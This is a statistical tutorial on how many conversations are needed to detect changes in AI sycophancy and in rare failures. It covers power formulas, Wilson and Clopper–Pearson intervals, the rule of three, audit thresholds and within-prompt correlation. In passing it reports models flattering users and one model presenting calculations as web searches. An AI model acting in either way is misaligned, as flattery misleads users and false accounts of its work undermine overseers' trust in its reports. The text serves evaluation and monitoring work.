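A one-sided test checks only for a rise, so it suits a team that would treat a fall the same as no change. This is often true of a check before release, where the team holds the update back if sycophancy has risen and ships it otherwise. The team must choose the direction before seeing any results, and it can't then report a fall as an improvement. A one-sided test at 5 percent needs fewer conversations than a two-sided test at 5 percent, but it falsely reports a rise 5 percent of the time instead of 2.5 percent. Keeping that rate at 2.5 percent would require the same 435 conversations as the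 two-sided test.

Treating the baseline as known makes sense if the team has a very large sample from the old model, taken on the same kind of prompts and graded in the same way. Few teams have that, but many have some comparable old conversations, and the formula extends to samples of unequal size. The tester needs 249 conversations from the new model with 1,000 from the old one, 213 with 2,000, and 190 with 10,000. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the first one or two thousand old conversations, and the tester can get it without treating the baseline as exact.

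### How the number grows as the change shrinks

The change appears squared in the bottom of the formula, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of conversations. From a baseline of 5 percent, the numbers are:

| New rate | Change | Conversations per model |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10 points | 141 |
| 10% | 5 points | 435 |
| 7.5% | 2.5 points | 1,471 |
| 6% | 1 point | 8,158 |
| 5.5% | 0.5 points | 31,234 |

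Reducing the change to be detected from 5 points to 2.5 multiplies the number of conversations needed by 3.4. The multiplier is less than four because the measured rate is less noisy when the new rate is 7.5 percent than when it is 10 percent. This effect is smaller for smaller changes, so going from 1 point to half a point multiplies the number by 3.8.

The starting rate also matters. A rise from 50 to 55 percent is also 5 points, but detecting it takes 1,565 conversations per model, because yes/no results vary most when both answers are equally likely. A change of a fixed number of points is therefore easier to detect when the behavior is uncommon.

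Changes in uncommon behaviors are rarely that large, however. If a model is sycophantic in 1 percent of conversations, a tester is more likely to worry about a rise to 2 percent than to 6. For a doubling from a small rate p, the change is p, and the two variances p(1 − p) and 2p(1 − 2p) add up to about 3p. The squared sum of 1.96 and 0.842 is 7.85, so the formula shrinks to

n ≈ 7.85 × 3p / p² ≈ 23.5 / p

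The table compares this shortcut with the full formula:

| Doubling | Full formula | 23.5/p | Expected sycophantic conversations, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 82 | 118 | 16 and 33 |
| 5% to 10% | 435 | 470 | 22 and 44 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,319 | 2,350 | 23 and 46 |

The shortcut overestimates the number of conversations by 31 to 36 in every row, which is a large error at 20 percent and a negligible one at 1 percent.

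To detect a doubling, the tester needs to collect around 23 examples of the behavior from the old model and around 46 from the new one (last column). Finding that many takes more conversations when the behavior is rarer, so rates far below 1 percent need a different approach.

The formula gives the same answer in both directions, so confirming that a fix has halved sycophancy from 10 to 5 percent also takes 435 conversations per model. Each further halving takes more conversations to confirm, and the next one, from 5 to 2.5 percent, takes 906 per model.

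### Published changes in sycophancy

After withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, OpenAI trained its next main model, GPT-5, to be less so. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the results of an offline evaluation, in which the company gave each model a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could elicit a bad response, and scored the replies for sycophancy. GPT-4o scored 0.145. The faster version of GPT-5, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052. (One sentence in the document lists these scores in the opposite order, but its table makes the assignment clear.)

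If the scores are rates of 14.5 and 5.2 percent, detecting the difference takes 160 conversations per model. OpenAI says only that the scores reflect the level of sycophancy, so some replies may have received scores between 0 and 1. In that case, 160 is more than enough, because fractional scores vary no more than yes/no scores with the same average. Miller makes the same point about standard errors.

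The slower version, gpt-5-thinking, scored 0.040, and OpenAI says it outperformed both other models. If the scores are read as rates, distinguishing 5.2 percent from 4.0 percent would take about 4,780 conversations per model. A prompt-by-prompt comparison might need fewer, because the models received the same messages. OpenAI does not say how many messages it used, so the improvement over GPT-4o is much more trustworthy than the ranking of the two new models.

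OpenAI also measured sycophancy in real traffic during early A/B tests. Its prevalence with gpt-5-main was 69 percent lower than with GPT-4o for free users and 75 percent lower for paying users. These are relative reductions, and OpenAI does not give the underlying rates. Detecting a 69 percent reduction would take about 420 responses per model if 5 percent of GPT-4o's responses to free users were sycophantic, and about 2,100 if 1 percent were.

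Anthropic also leaves the starting rate out of its text when it reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in relationship guidance. Detecting a halving takes 58 conversations per model if the starting rate is 50 percent, 152 if it is 25 percent and 435 if it is 10 percent. Anthropic found a rate of 25 percent in ordinary relationship conversations, but the starting rate in this comparison could be quite different because Anthropic tested the new model by having it continue conversations in which earlier versions had already been sycophantic.

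The calculation is simple when Anthropic gives both rates. For example, it found the behavior in 18 percent of conversations where users pushed back and 9 percent of those where they did not. Distinguishing these rates takes 226 conversations of each kind, far fewer than Anthropic had.

### Intervals for the result

After sampling the conversations, the tester should report a range for each rate as well as a verdict on whether the rate changed. The usual range is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large independent samples approximately follow a bell curve. This range works poorly for uncommon behaviors because the standard error is calculated from the observed rate. A sample that happens to contain few sycophantic conversations therefore produces both a low estimate and a narrow range.

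The Wilson interval avoids this by using the standard error that each possible true rate would have. It contains every rate p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate. Solving for p gives the two ends of the range:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The middle of this range is the rate the tester would get after adding about two sycophantic conversations and two others to the sample. This adjustment keeps the range from shrinking to a single point or extending below zero.

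The Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, does not use a normal approximation. It contains every rate that an exact binomial test would not reject. It covers the true rate at least 95 percent of the time but is usually wider than necessary. A Bayesian interval can start from a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible. If k of n conversations are sycophantic, the posterior distribution of the rate is then a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. The interval is the middle 95 percent of this distribution, so given that prior, it has a 95 percent probability of containing the true rate.

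| Method | 1 sycophantic conversation out of 20 | 5 out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (central limit theorem) | −4.6% to 14.6% | 1.7% to 18.3% |
| Wilson | 0.9% to 23.6% | 4.3% to 21.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.1% to 24.9% | 3.3% to 21.8% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1.2% to 23.8% | 4.4% to 21.4% |

The Wilson and Bayesian ranges are nearly the same, although they rest on different reasoning. The usual interval sets its upper limit too low, and the upper limit matters most to someone worried about sycophancy.

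Bowyer and colleagues argue that language model evaluations should stop using the usual confidence interval for samples smaller than a few hundred. In their simulations with 3 to 100 questions, both this interval and the bootstrap, which estimates noise by repeatedly resampling the data, fell short of their stated coverage. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at every sample size.

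For uncommon behaviors, the usual interval covers the true rate less often than its average of 92.5 percent at 100 questions. If the true rate is 5 percent, its coverage at 100 conversations is only 88 percent under the binomial distribution, compared with 97 percent for Wilson's interval. It fails mostly in the 12 percent of samples with two or fewer sycophantic conversations, where its upper end is below 5 percent. At 435 conversations, the usual interval covers the true rate about 94 percent of the time.

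Miller recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that these work well with thousands of questions. They don't give a sample size at which the theorem becomes safe to use, because that depends too much on the circumstances. They argue that other methods are as easy to compute, no worse in large samples and much better in small ones. This is convincing for a single rate, because common statistics software already includes one of those methods, the Wilson interval.

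The sample-size formula also relies on a bell-curve approximation. This does little harm when the formula's answer is in the hundreds, but small answers are less reliable. For a jump from 5 to 50 percent, the formula gives 15 conversations per model, which is too few for Fisher's test to reach 80 percent power. In such cases, simulating the test, as Card and colleagues recommend, gives a better estimate.

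Bayesian intervals also have a weakness, because they depend on the prior. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior throughout, and they found that it generally did at least as well as the central limit theorem, even when most of the models they simulated were very good or very bad. They say that a prior based on real knowledge could give narrower intervals, but warn that the choice can be arbitrary and introduce bias. This bias is a particular problem when testing for a change. Suppose a tester gives past experience with the old model the weight of 1,000 conversations at a rate of 5 percent, then finds 44 sycophantic conversations out of 435 with the new model. The combined estimate is 6.6 percent, compared with the observed 10.1 percent, so the prior removes most of the rise from the estimate.

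To find a range for the difference between two models, the tester can combine their Wilson intervals by a method Robert Newcombe published in 1998. If the old model is sycophantic in 22 of 435 conversations and the new one in 44, the rise is 5.1 points, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 8.7. The usual interval gives 1.6 to 8.6, so the choice of method hardly matters at this sample size. Both ranges are wide because 435 conversations per model are enough to detect a doubling but too few to measure it precisely. Estimating the rise to within 2 points takes about 1,320 conversations per model, and to within 1 point about 5,280.

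## Rare failures and the rule of three

A failure that occurs in 1 conversation in 1,000 will usually not appear in a hands-on check of 50 conversations. When the tester finds no failures, the usual confidence interval has no width, so it doesn't show how high the failure rate could be. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) describes the same problem in clinical studies, where researchers who saw no adverse events commonly reported no interval. But a count of zero does limit how high the failure rate can plausibly be, and the limit is easy to calculate.

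### Deriving the rule

If a model fails in a fraction p of its conversations, one conversation is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent conversations are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

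p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if n independent conversations contain no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

The rule comes from medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces it to 1975, but later authors usually cite a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths for their new keyhole operations. They applied it to published series of gallbladder and appendix operations, none of which reported a blood-vessel injury that caused death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% for the largest series to 12% for the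 smallest.

The approximation is slightly too high in small samples, as a comparison with the exact bounds shows:

| Clean conversations | 3/n | Exact one-sided bound | Exact two-sided bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% | 16.8% |
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.30% | 0.37% |

The last column is higher because a two-sided 95 percent interval allows a 2.5 percent error at each end. Its upper end is the failure rate at which a sample of n has a 2.5 percent chance of containing no failures. This rate is about 3.7/n, since ln 0.025 is −3.69. Bland uses this interval in *Detecting a single event* and concludes that it takes about 350 clean cases to show that a rate is below 1 percent, compared with about 300 by the rule of three.

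When the count is zero, the lower end of the interval is always zero, so the 2.5 percent set aside for errors at that end goes unused. A tester who only wants to know how high the rate could be can reasonably use 3/n. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen point out in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009) that the rule follows from the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit and from no other popular method of that kind. Anyone comparing bounds from two sources should therefore check how each was calculated.

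### What 50 clean conversations mean

Suppose a tester worried about the rise in sycophancy from 5 to 10 percent holds 50 conversations with the new model and finds no sycophancy. The chance of such a sample depends on the true rate:

| True rate | Chance that all 50 conversations are clean |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% |

The clean sample is good evidence that the rate has not doubled to 10 percent, since a doubled rate would produce a clean sample only about once in 200 tries. The old rate of 5 percent would produce one 15 times as often. The sample remains compatible with that rate, which lies just below the upper bound of 5.8 percent. Few testers will get a clean sample, though, because even if the update changed nothing, 92 percent of samples would contain at least one sycophantic conversation.

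A clean sample of 50 conversations is weak evidence against rarer failures. A model that fails once in 1,000 conversations will still produce a clean sample 95 percent of the time, almost as often as a model that never fails.

The bound also applies only to the mix of prompts in the sample. According to the review of drug-safety methods, the rule works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex, and it works for topics too. If 12 percent of the 50 conversations are about relationships, as in Anthropic's sample of guidance conversations, the tester has six of them. If all six are clean, the upper bound for that topic is 39 percent. Anthropic measured a sycophancy rate of 25 percent on that topic, so the sample could not show that the model's rate is lower.

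Tuyl and colleagues also warn that a tester who finds no failures in n conversations may find more than three in the next n. The 3/n bound on the rate limits the average count over many samples of that size, and a single sample can exceed the average. If the tester starts from a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible, the chance that the next n conversations contain k or more failures is about 1/2ᵏ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about a half, and the chance of four or more is about 6 percent. They suggest a "Rule of Four" for the count in a future sample. A tester who found no failures in 50 conversations last month and finds one or two in 50 this month therefore has little reason to think that the model has changed.

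### Estimating a rate from a count of zero

The upper bound is a poor estimate of the rate. Suppose one model shows no failures in 50 conversations and another shows two in 100. If the tester uses 3/n for the first model and the observed rate for the second, the model with no failures appears three times as bad, at 6 percent against 2 percent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes this kind of mixture in medical decisions and adds that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic.

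The observed rate of zero is also a poor estimate, because it implies that the failure can never happen. Zero also causes problems when scoring forecasts. Williams and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers who forecast behavior rates before release, judged their forecasts partly by the ratio of the predicted rate to the observed rate, which is undefined when the observed rate is zero. They also scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the eventual count, so a forecast of exactly zero would get an infinitely bad score if even one failure occurred.

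They avoided both problems with Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces K failures in N conversations with the estimate

(K + ½) / (N + 1)

This is the rate a tester would get after adding one conversation to the sample and counting it as half a failure. It is 0.98 percent for no failures in 50 conversations and about 0.07 per 100,000 for none in 700,000. The adjustment makes little difference when the sample contains many failures.

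The formula comes from a Bayesian calculation with the Jeffreys prior, a beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½. A uniform prior gives (K + 1)/(N + 2) instead. For 22 failures in 435 conversations, the two estimates are 5.2 and 5.3 percent. For no failures in 50, they are 0.98 and 1.9 percent, so switching to the uniform prior nearly doubles the estimate. Smoothing a count of zero makes later calculations possible, but the result reflects only the sample size and the prior. With the Jeffreys prior, a tester who sees no failures in 50 conversations gets 0.98 percent whether the true rate is 1 in 200 or 1 in a billion.

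Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object to both of these priors because each puts half its weight on rates above 50 percent, which is implausible for a rare failure. They recommend a prior based on real knowledge and illustrate it with an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent on the new agent's risk, 12 times the known risk of the old one. With a prior whose average equals the old agent's risk, Winkler and colleagues get an estimate of 0.022 percent and an upper bound of 0.11 percent.

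By that estimate, the new agent is about seven times safer than the old one. But the old agent would also cause no reactions in 167 patients 78 percent of the time, so the trial is hardly any evidence of an improvement. The estimate comes almost entirely from the prior, which is equivalent to having seen 0.042 reactions in 28 patients and puts about 80 percent of its weight on risks below 1 in 10,000. Winkler and colleagues are right that a uniform prior is unrealistic here, but a tester checking whether an update has made a model worse should not start from a prior that already favors a very low rate. The 3/n bound at least makes it obvious how little a small sample can rule out.

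### How many conversations it takes to see a failure

The rule also works in reverse. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs about 3/p conversations. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05, 0.10 or 0.50 and solving for n gives the exact numbers:

| Failure rate | 50% chance of seeing one | 90% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 299 |
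| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 23,025 | 29,956 |

A failure that occurs in 1 in 1,000 conversations appears once on average in a sample of 1,000, but some samples contain two or three and 37 percent contain none. A tester who samples 50 conversations has only a 5 percent chance of seeing it.

Adding testers helps if someone combines their results. If twenty testers each hold 50 independent conversations, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them will see the 1-in-1,000 failure. If any do, it will probably be only one or two, and the rest will report a clean check. A team that goes by what most testers saw will ignore the failure. The combined count, such as one failure in 1,000 conversations, is a more useful summary.

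Automated tests can use far larger samples. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had several OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. They calculate that a failure with a rate of 0.003 percent had a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once, consistent with the rule of three.

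Even samples of this size miss the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A test of 1 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of including one, and a test would need 30 million conversations to have a 95 percent chance. A service with a million conversations a day would have such a failure every ten days on average.

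### What one sighting establishes

If one of the 50 conversations does contain the failure, the tester has learned that the model can fail in this way on a prompt that someone actually typed. For a severe failure, that may be enough to justify an investigation. For example, if the model told a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine, the team should investigate whatever the rate.

One sighting is much less informative about how often the failure happens. The Clopper–Pearson interval for one failure in 50 runs is 0.05 to 10.6 percent, so the upper end is about 200 times the lower. The observed rate of 2 percent may be far too high. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, 95 percent of testers will see no failures in 50 runs, and the rest will report a rate of 2 percent or more, at least 20 times the true one. The same exaggeration affects statistically significant results from small samples.

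The one-sided upper bound rises with each sighting. It is about 3/n for none, 4.7/n for one and 6.3/n for two.

Seeing a failure once also does not show that it is new. Suppose the tester held the same number of conversations with the old model and never saw it. If the two models have the same rate, each failure is equally likely to come from either. The chance that k failures all come from the same model is then 2/2ᵏ, which is what Fisher's exact test gives for rare failures in large samples. With five failures against none, that is 6 percent, and with six it is 3 percent. The tester needs to see the failure six times with the new model and never with the old one before reporting a change at the 5 percent level. (With only 20 conversations per model, five against none was just enough.) Holding more conversations makes it easier to reach six failures but does not reduce the number required.

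A sighting may also be a false positive. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes the medical case that got Winkler and colleagues interested in zero counts. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program for certain metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 babies without the disorder had correctly tested negative. The disorder she tested positive for affects about 1 baby in 250,000. If the test never gave false positives, she certainly had it, but if it gave one for every 13,000 healthy babies, the probability that she had it was only 4.9 percent, because false positives would still be far more common than the disorder.

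The same thing can happen when an automatic grader reads thousands of conversations and flags one. If the failure is much rarer than the grader's false alarms, the flag is probably a false alarm. But a conversation is easier to recheck than a baby's blood, because someone on the team can read it.

The family's case also shows how a cautious bound can mislead. If the false-positive rate is 3/13,000, the probability that the baby had the disorder is below 2 percent. If the rate is 1/14,000, the estimate Winkler and colleagues prefer, the probability is about 5 percent. Using a high false-positive rate seems cautious, but it makes the disorder look less likely, which led to too little concern about the child.

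### OpenAI's detection threshold

Williams and colleagues wanted to estimate how common a failure could be if nobody had thought of it in advance, which is harder than looking for a known failure. Before looking at how GPT-5.4 had behaved with users, they preregistered (publicly recorded) the hypothesis that no new type of misbehavior occurred in ChatGPT conversations at or above a certain rate. They then used an automated audit to search about 700,000 conversations from the second and third weeks after the model's release.

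By the rule of three, a failure that never appears in 700,000 conversations probably has a rate below 0.00043 percent. OpenAI's threshold is 0.00286 percent, nearly seven times as high.

Part of the difference comes from what the audit was assumed to be able to find. A grader looking for harassment can count a single case, but an audit for unknown failures has to identify several odd replies as one type. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would find every new type that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and made no claim about rarer ones. A type with an expected count of ten will appear fewer than ten times in 46 percent of samples, and reducing that probability to 5 percent requires an expected count of 15.7.

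The rest of the difference comes from allowing for up to ten new types. If each of ten types had a 5 percent chance of falling short of ten appearances, the chance that at least one did so could be 40 percent or more. The researchers therefore divided the 5 percent by ten and required

P(fewer than 10 appearances in N conversations) ≤ 0.05/10 = 0.005

This pushes the expected count up to 20, and 20/700,000 is 0.00286 percent. Here is how each requirement affects the threshold:

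| Appearances needed | New types allowed for | Expected count | Threshold with 700,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.00043% |
| 1 | 10 | 5.3 | 0.00076% |
| 10 | 1 | 15.7 | 0.00224% |
| 10 | 10 | 20.0 | 0.00286% |

Most of the increase comes from needing ten appearances. Allowing for ten types adds less, because the probability of a low count falls quickly as the expected count grows.

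The audit found no new type of misbehavior in the GPT-5.4 conversations, as the researchers had predicted. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the audit would detect any type that appeared ten times. The only support for that is an earlier retrospective test, in which the audit found calculations that the model had presented as web searches, a behavior OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because the behavior was relatively common. At its rate in GPT-5.4, 700,000 conversations would contain about 250 cases, and an audit that detects a behavior with 250 cases could still miss one with ten.

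If the audit recognized only half of the cases of a new type and still needed to recognize ten, the expected count would have to be 40, and the threshold would double to 0.0057 percent. Even at a rate just below the published threshold, a new failure would occur about 28 times a day in a service with a million daily conversations.

### Detecting a change in a rare failure

Detecting that a failure has become more common usually takes far more conversations than seeing it once. If a failure occurs in 0.1 percent of conversations, a tester needs 2,995 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. To detect a doubling to 0.2 percent with 80 percent power, the sample-size formula gives about 23,500 conversations per model, or 47,000 in total. The second sample is larger because detecting the doubling takes about 70 failures across the two models, rather than just one.

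The shortcut for doublings, 23.5/p, extends to other increases. If the rate rises from p to r times p, the number of conversations per model is about

n ≈ 7.85 × (1 + r) / [p × (r − 1)²]

If the starting rate is 0.1 percent, detecting a rise to 0.3 percent takes about 7,800 conversations per model. Detecting a rise to 0.15 percent takes about 78,000, and detecting a rise to 0.11 percent takes about 1.6 million.

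OpenAI's measurements from ChatGPT include changes of very different sizes. The table shows the rates of three kinds of disallowed content per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI graded one reply from each sampled conversation, so the number of replies needed equals the number of conversations needed.

| Content | Rate per 100,000, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one case with GPT-5.4 | Conversations per model to detect the rise |
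|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.8 to 4.6 | 65,000 | 290,000 |
| Hate | 17.8 to 39.0 | 7,700 | 99,000 |
| Harassment | 56.0 to 63.4 | 4,700 | 1.7 million |

Harassment is the most common of the three, but its increase is the hardest to detect because the rate rose by only 13 percent. Hate more than doubled, so 99,000 conversations per model are enough to detect the change. Extremism rose more than fivefold, but it is so rare that detecting the change still takes about 290,000 conversations per model. That figure is rough because a sample of that size would contain only two or three extremism cases from GPT-5.2, too few for the formula's bell curve to be accurate.

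Williams and colleagues report using about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. If the rates come from these samples, the rise in hate is 5.6 times its standard error, far too large for sampling noise to explain. The rise in harassment is only 1.2 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance, even with 900,000 conversations in total.

Even the rise in hate may not be entirely due to the new model. The formula accounts for chance variation in the sample, but users' conversations also change from week to week, and OpenAI adjusts its models' instructions after release. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, rates varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. The rate of hate per 100,000 was 11.4, 38.0, 17.8 and 39.0 for four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. A significant difference between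 two of these figures shows that the rate changed between two periods, but the new model is only one possible cause.

### Why rare failures matter at deployment scale

Failures too rare to show up in testing can still be common in use, because users hold far more conversations than testers do. Suppose an update raises a model's failure rate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. A tester who holds 50 conversations with each version has an 86 percent chance of seeing no failures at all. In a service with a million conversations a day, the update raises the number of daily failures from 1,000 to 2,000.

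At the measured rate of 39.0 per 100,000, a million replies include about 390 with hateful content, while a sample of 50 has about a 2 percent chance of including one. The rise in harassment from 56.0 to 63.4 per 100,000 adds 74 cases per million replies.

Once the new model is in service, a company that produces a million replies a day collects a sample of 1.7 million in less than two days. If it has an equally large sample from the old model and can afford to grade both, it can detect a rise as small as the one in harassment. By then, the update has produced about 126 additional cases.

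## Repeated prompts and paired comparisons

The sample sizes so far assume that each conversation starts from a different prompt. Writing hundreds of prompts takes days, but software can collect more replies to an existing prompt in minutes, so a team that needs 435 conversations per model may write 50 prompts and collect 10 replies to each. The resulting 500 conversations per model may carry no more information than 135 independent ones.

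### Within-prompt correlation

Some prompts elicit sycophancy more often than others, so replies to the same prompt tend to be similar. If a model is sycophantic 5 percent of the time on every prompt, ten replies to one prompt are as informative as one reply to each of ten prompts. If it is always sycophantic on one prompt in twenty and never on the rest, the first reply to a prompt shows whether all replies to it will be sycophantic, so nine more add no information.

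Most models fall somewhere between these extremes. The within-prompt correlation, r, is the correlation between the yes/no results of two replies to the same prompt. If the prompts' individual rates have mean p and variance V, then

r = V / [p(1 − p)]

This is 0 if all prompts have the same rate and 1 if each prompt always gives the same result. With k prompts and m replies to each, the variance of the observed rate is

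[p(1 − p) / km] × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The first bracket is the variance for km independent conversations, and the second is called the design effect. Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent conversations that would carry as much information. With 10 replies per prompt and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so 500 conversations carry as much information as 500 / 3.7, or about 135, independent ones.

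At a rate of 5 percent, the standard error is then 1.9 percentage points instead of 1.0. If a team tests each model on its own set of 50 prompts and treats all the replies as independent, it will report a change about 31 percent of the time when the update changed nothing, instead of the intended 5 percent.

A correlation of 0.3 may be low. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests reasoning and retrieval. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports eight runs per task for eleven recent models. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69 percent of individual runs. If every task had the same 69 percent chance, the model would pass all eight runs on only 5 percent of tasks, but it did so on 44 percent. The probability of passing two runs of the same task is p² + r ·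 p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate for individual runs and r is the correlation. The published figures for two runs therefore imply a correlation of about 0.6 for this model and 0.4 to 0.7 across all eleven. These tests measure success at tasks, and the correlation for sycophancy could differ. If it is 0.6, the 500 replies give only as much information as 78 independent conversations.

The tester needs a value of r to plan a test but not to analyze the results, because averaging the replies to each prompt and treating the 50 averages as the data gives the right standard error.

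### More prompts or more replies

With r = 0.3, the same 500 conversations can be worth very different amounts:

| Prompts | Replies per prompt | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 135 |
| 100 | 5 | 227 |
| 250 | 2 | 385 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 |

As the number of replies per prompt grows, the effective sample size approaches k/r, so 50 prompts can never provide more information than 167 independent conversations. If a team already has 10 replies to each of 50 prompts, an eleventh reply to each would raise the effective sample size by about 2. One reply to each of 50 new prompts would raise it by as much as 50, if the team gives the old and new prompts suitable weights.

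Miller works through a case in which the prompts' rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, which makes r one third. Compared with one reply per prompt, two replies reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of replies can reduce it by more than two thirds.

Extra replies per prompt still make sense when prompts are expensive to write. If writing a prompt costs c times as much as collecting and grading a reply, the most economical number of replies per prompt is about √(c(1 − r)/r). For r = 0.3, that is one or two replies when the costs are equal and about five when a prompt costs ten times as much.

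They are also the right choice for a team that cares only about those 50 prompts, perhaps because each one caused trouble in the past. The only noise that matters then is the random variation among replies to the same prompt, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains, and the team can make its effect on the measured rate as small as it likes by sampling more replies. The result applies only to those prompts.

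### Shared prompts, linked prompts and long conversations

The same problem arises when several testers share a list of prompts. If ten testers each work through the same 50 prompts, their 500 conversations again give about as much information as 135 conversations that each use a different prompt. Dividing a list of 500 prompts among the testers avoids this.

Conversations held by the same tester can also be correlated, since a tester who argues with every answer will probably see more sycophancy than one who accepts the answers. If five testers hold 20 conversations each and the correlation within a tester's conversations is only 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the 100 conversations provide about as much information as 51 independent ones.

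A tester who chooses each prompt based on the last reply has even less independent evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses experts who try to provoke harmful replies this way. Kaur counts a hundred such prompts from one expert as one trial, and counts a second trial only if testing starts again with a different person or random seed and nothing carried over.

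Turns within a conversation are correlated too. Once the assistant has agreed with a user's mistaken claim, it generates its later replies from text that includes that agreement. If the correlation between turns is 0.5, 50 conversations of ten turns each provide about as much information as 91 independent turns. Grading one reply per conversation, as OpenAI did for its ChatGPT figures, avoids the problem.

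Publishing a count without its unit can make a rate impossible to recover. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful output in four cases. The rate per prompt is 4 out of 328, with an exact 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent. Users receive replies, so the rate per reply matters too, but Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful replies and the rest produced none, the observed rate per reply could be anywhere from 0.24 to 1.2 percent.

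### The beta-binomial model

The design effect corrects the standard error but does not describe how the failures are distributed among prompts. For that, statisticians often assume that the prompts' rates follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The number of failures s in m replies to a prompt then follows the beta-binomial distribution:

P(s) = C(m, s) · B(s + α, m − s + β) / B(α, β)

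Here B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The average rate is α/(α + β), and the within-prompt correlation is 1/(α + β + 1). A rate of 5 percent and a correlation of 0.3 therefore correspond to α = 0.117 and β = 2.217.

The model matters most when someone tries the same prompt many times. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen prompt produces at least one sycophantic reply, with an average rate of 5 percent:

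| Attempts per prompt | All prompts have the same rate | Rates vary, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 20% |
| 100 | 99% | 38% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 52% |

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) used the beta-binomial model to predict such figures from small samples. They had records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems from three collections: programming contests, mathematics, and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They chose the α and β that made a small part of the data most probable, then predicted how many problems the model would solve at least once in up to 1,000 attempts. For AdvBench, solving a problem meant producing the harmful reply.

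Their predictions were closer to the full data than those of two earlier methods. One fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the success rates and sometimes predicted rates above 100 percent. The other sorted the observed rates into bins and consistently underestimated success over many attempts.

Kazdan and colleagues also gave more attempts to the problems with the fewest successes, since prompts with very low rates determine the results over many attempts. On their real datasets, they could not easily separate the benefit of these extra attempts from that of the better statistical model. The method assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not cover an attacker who learns from each refusal. It also fails if the true rates do not resemble a beta distribution, and the data could not show rates below about 1 in 10,000. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) has since applied the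 approach to models that reason under a token limit.

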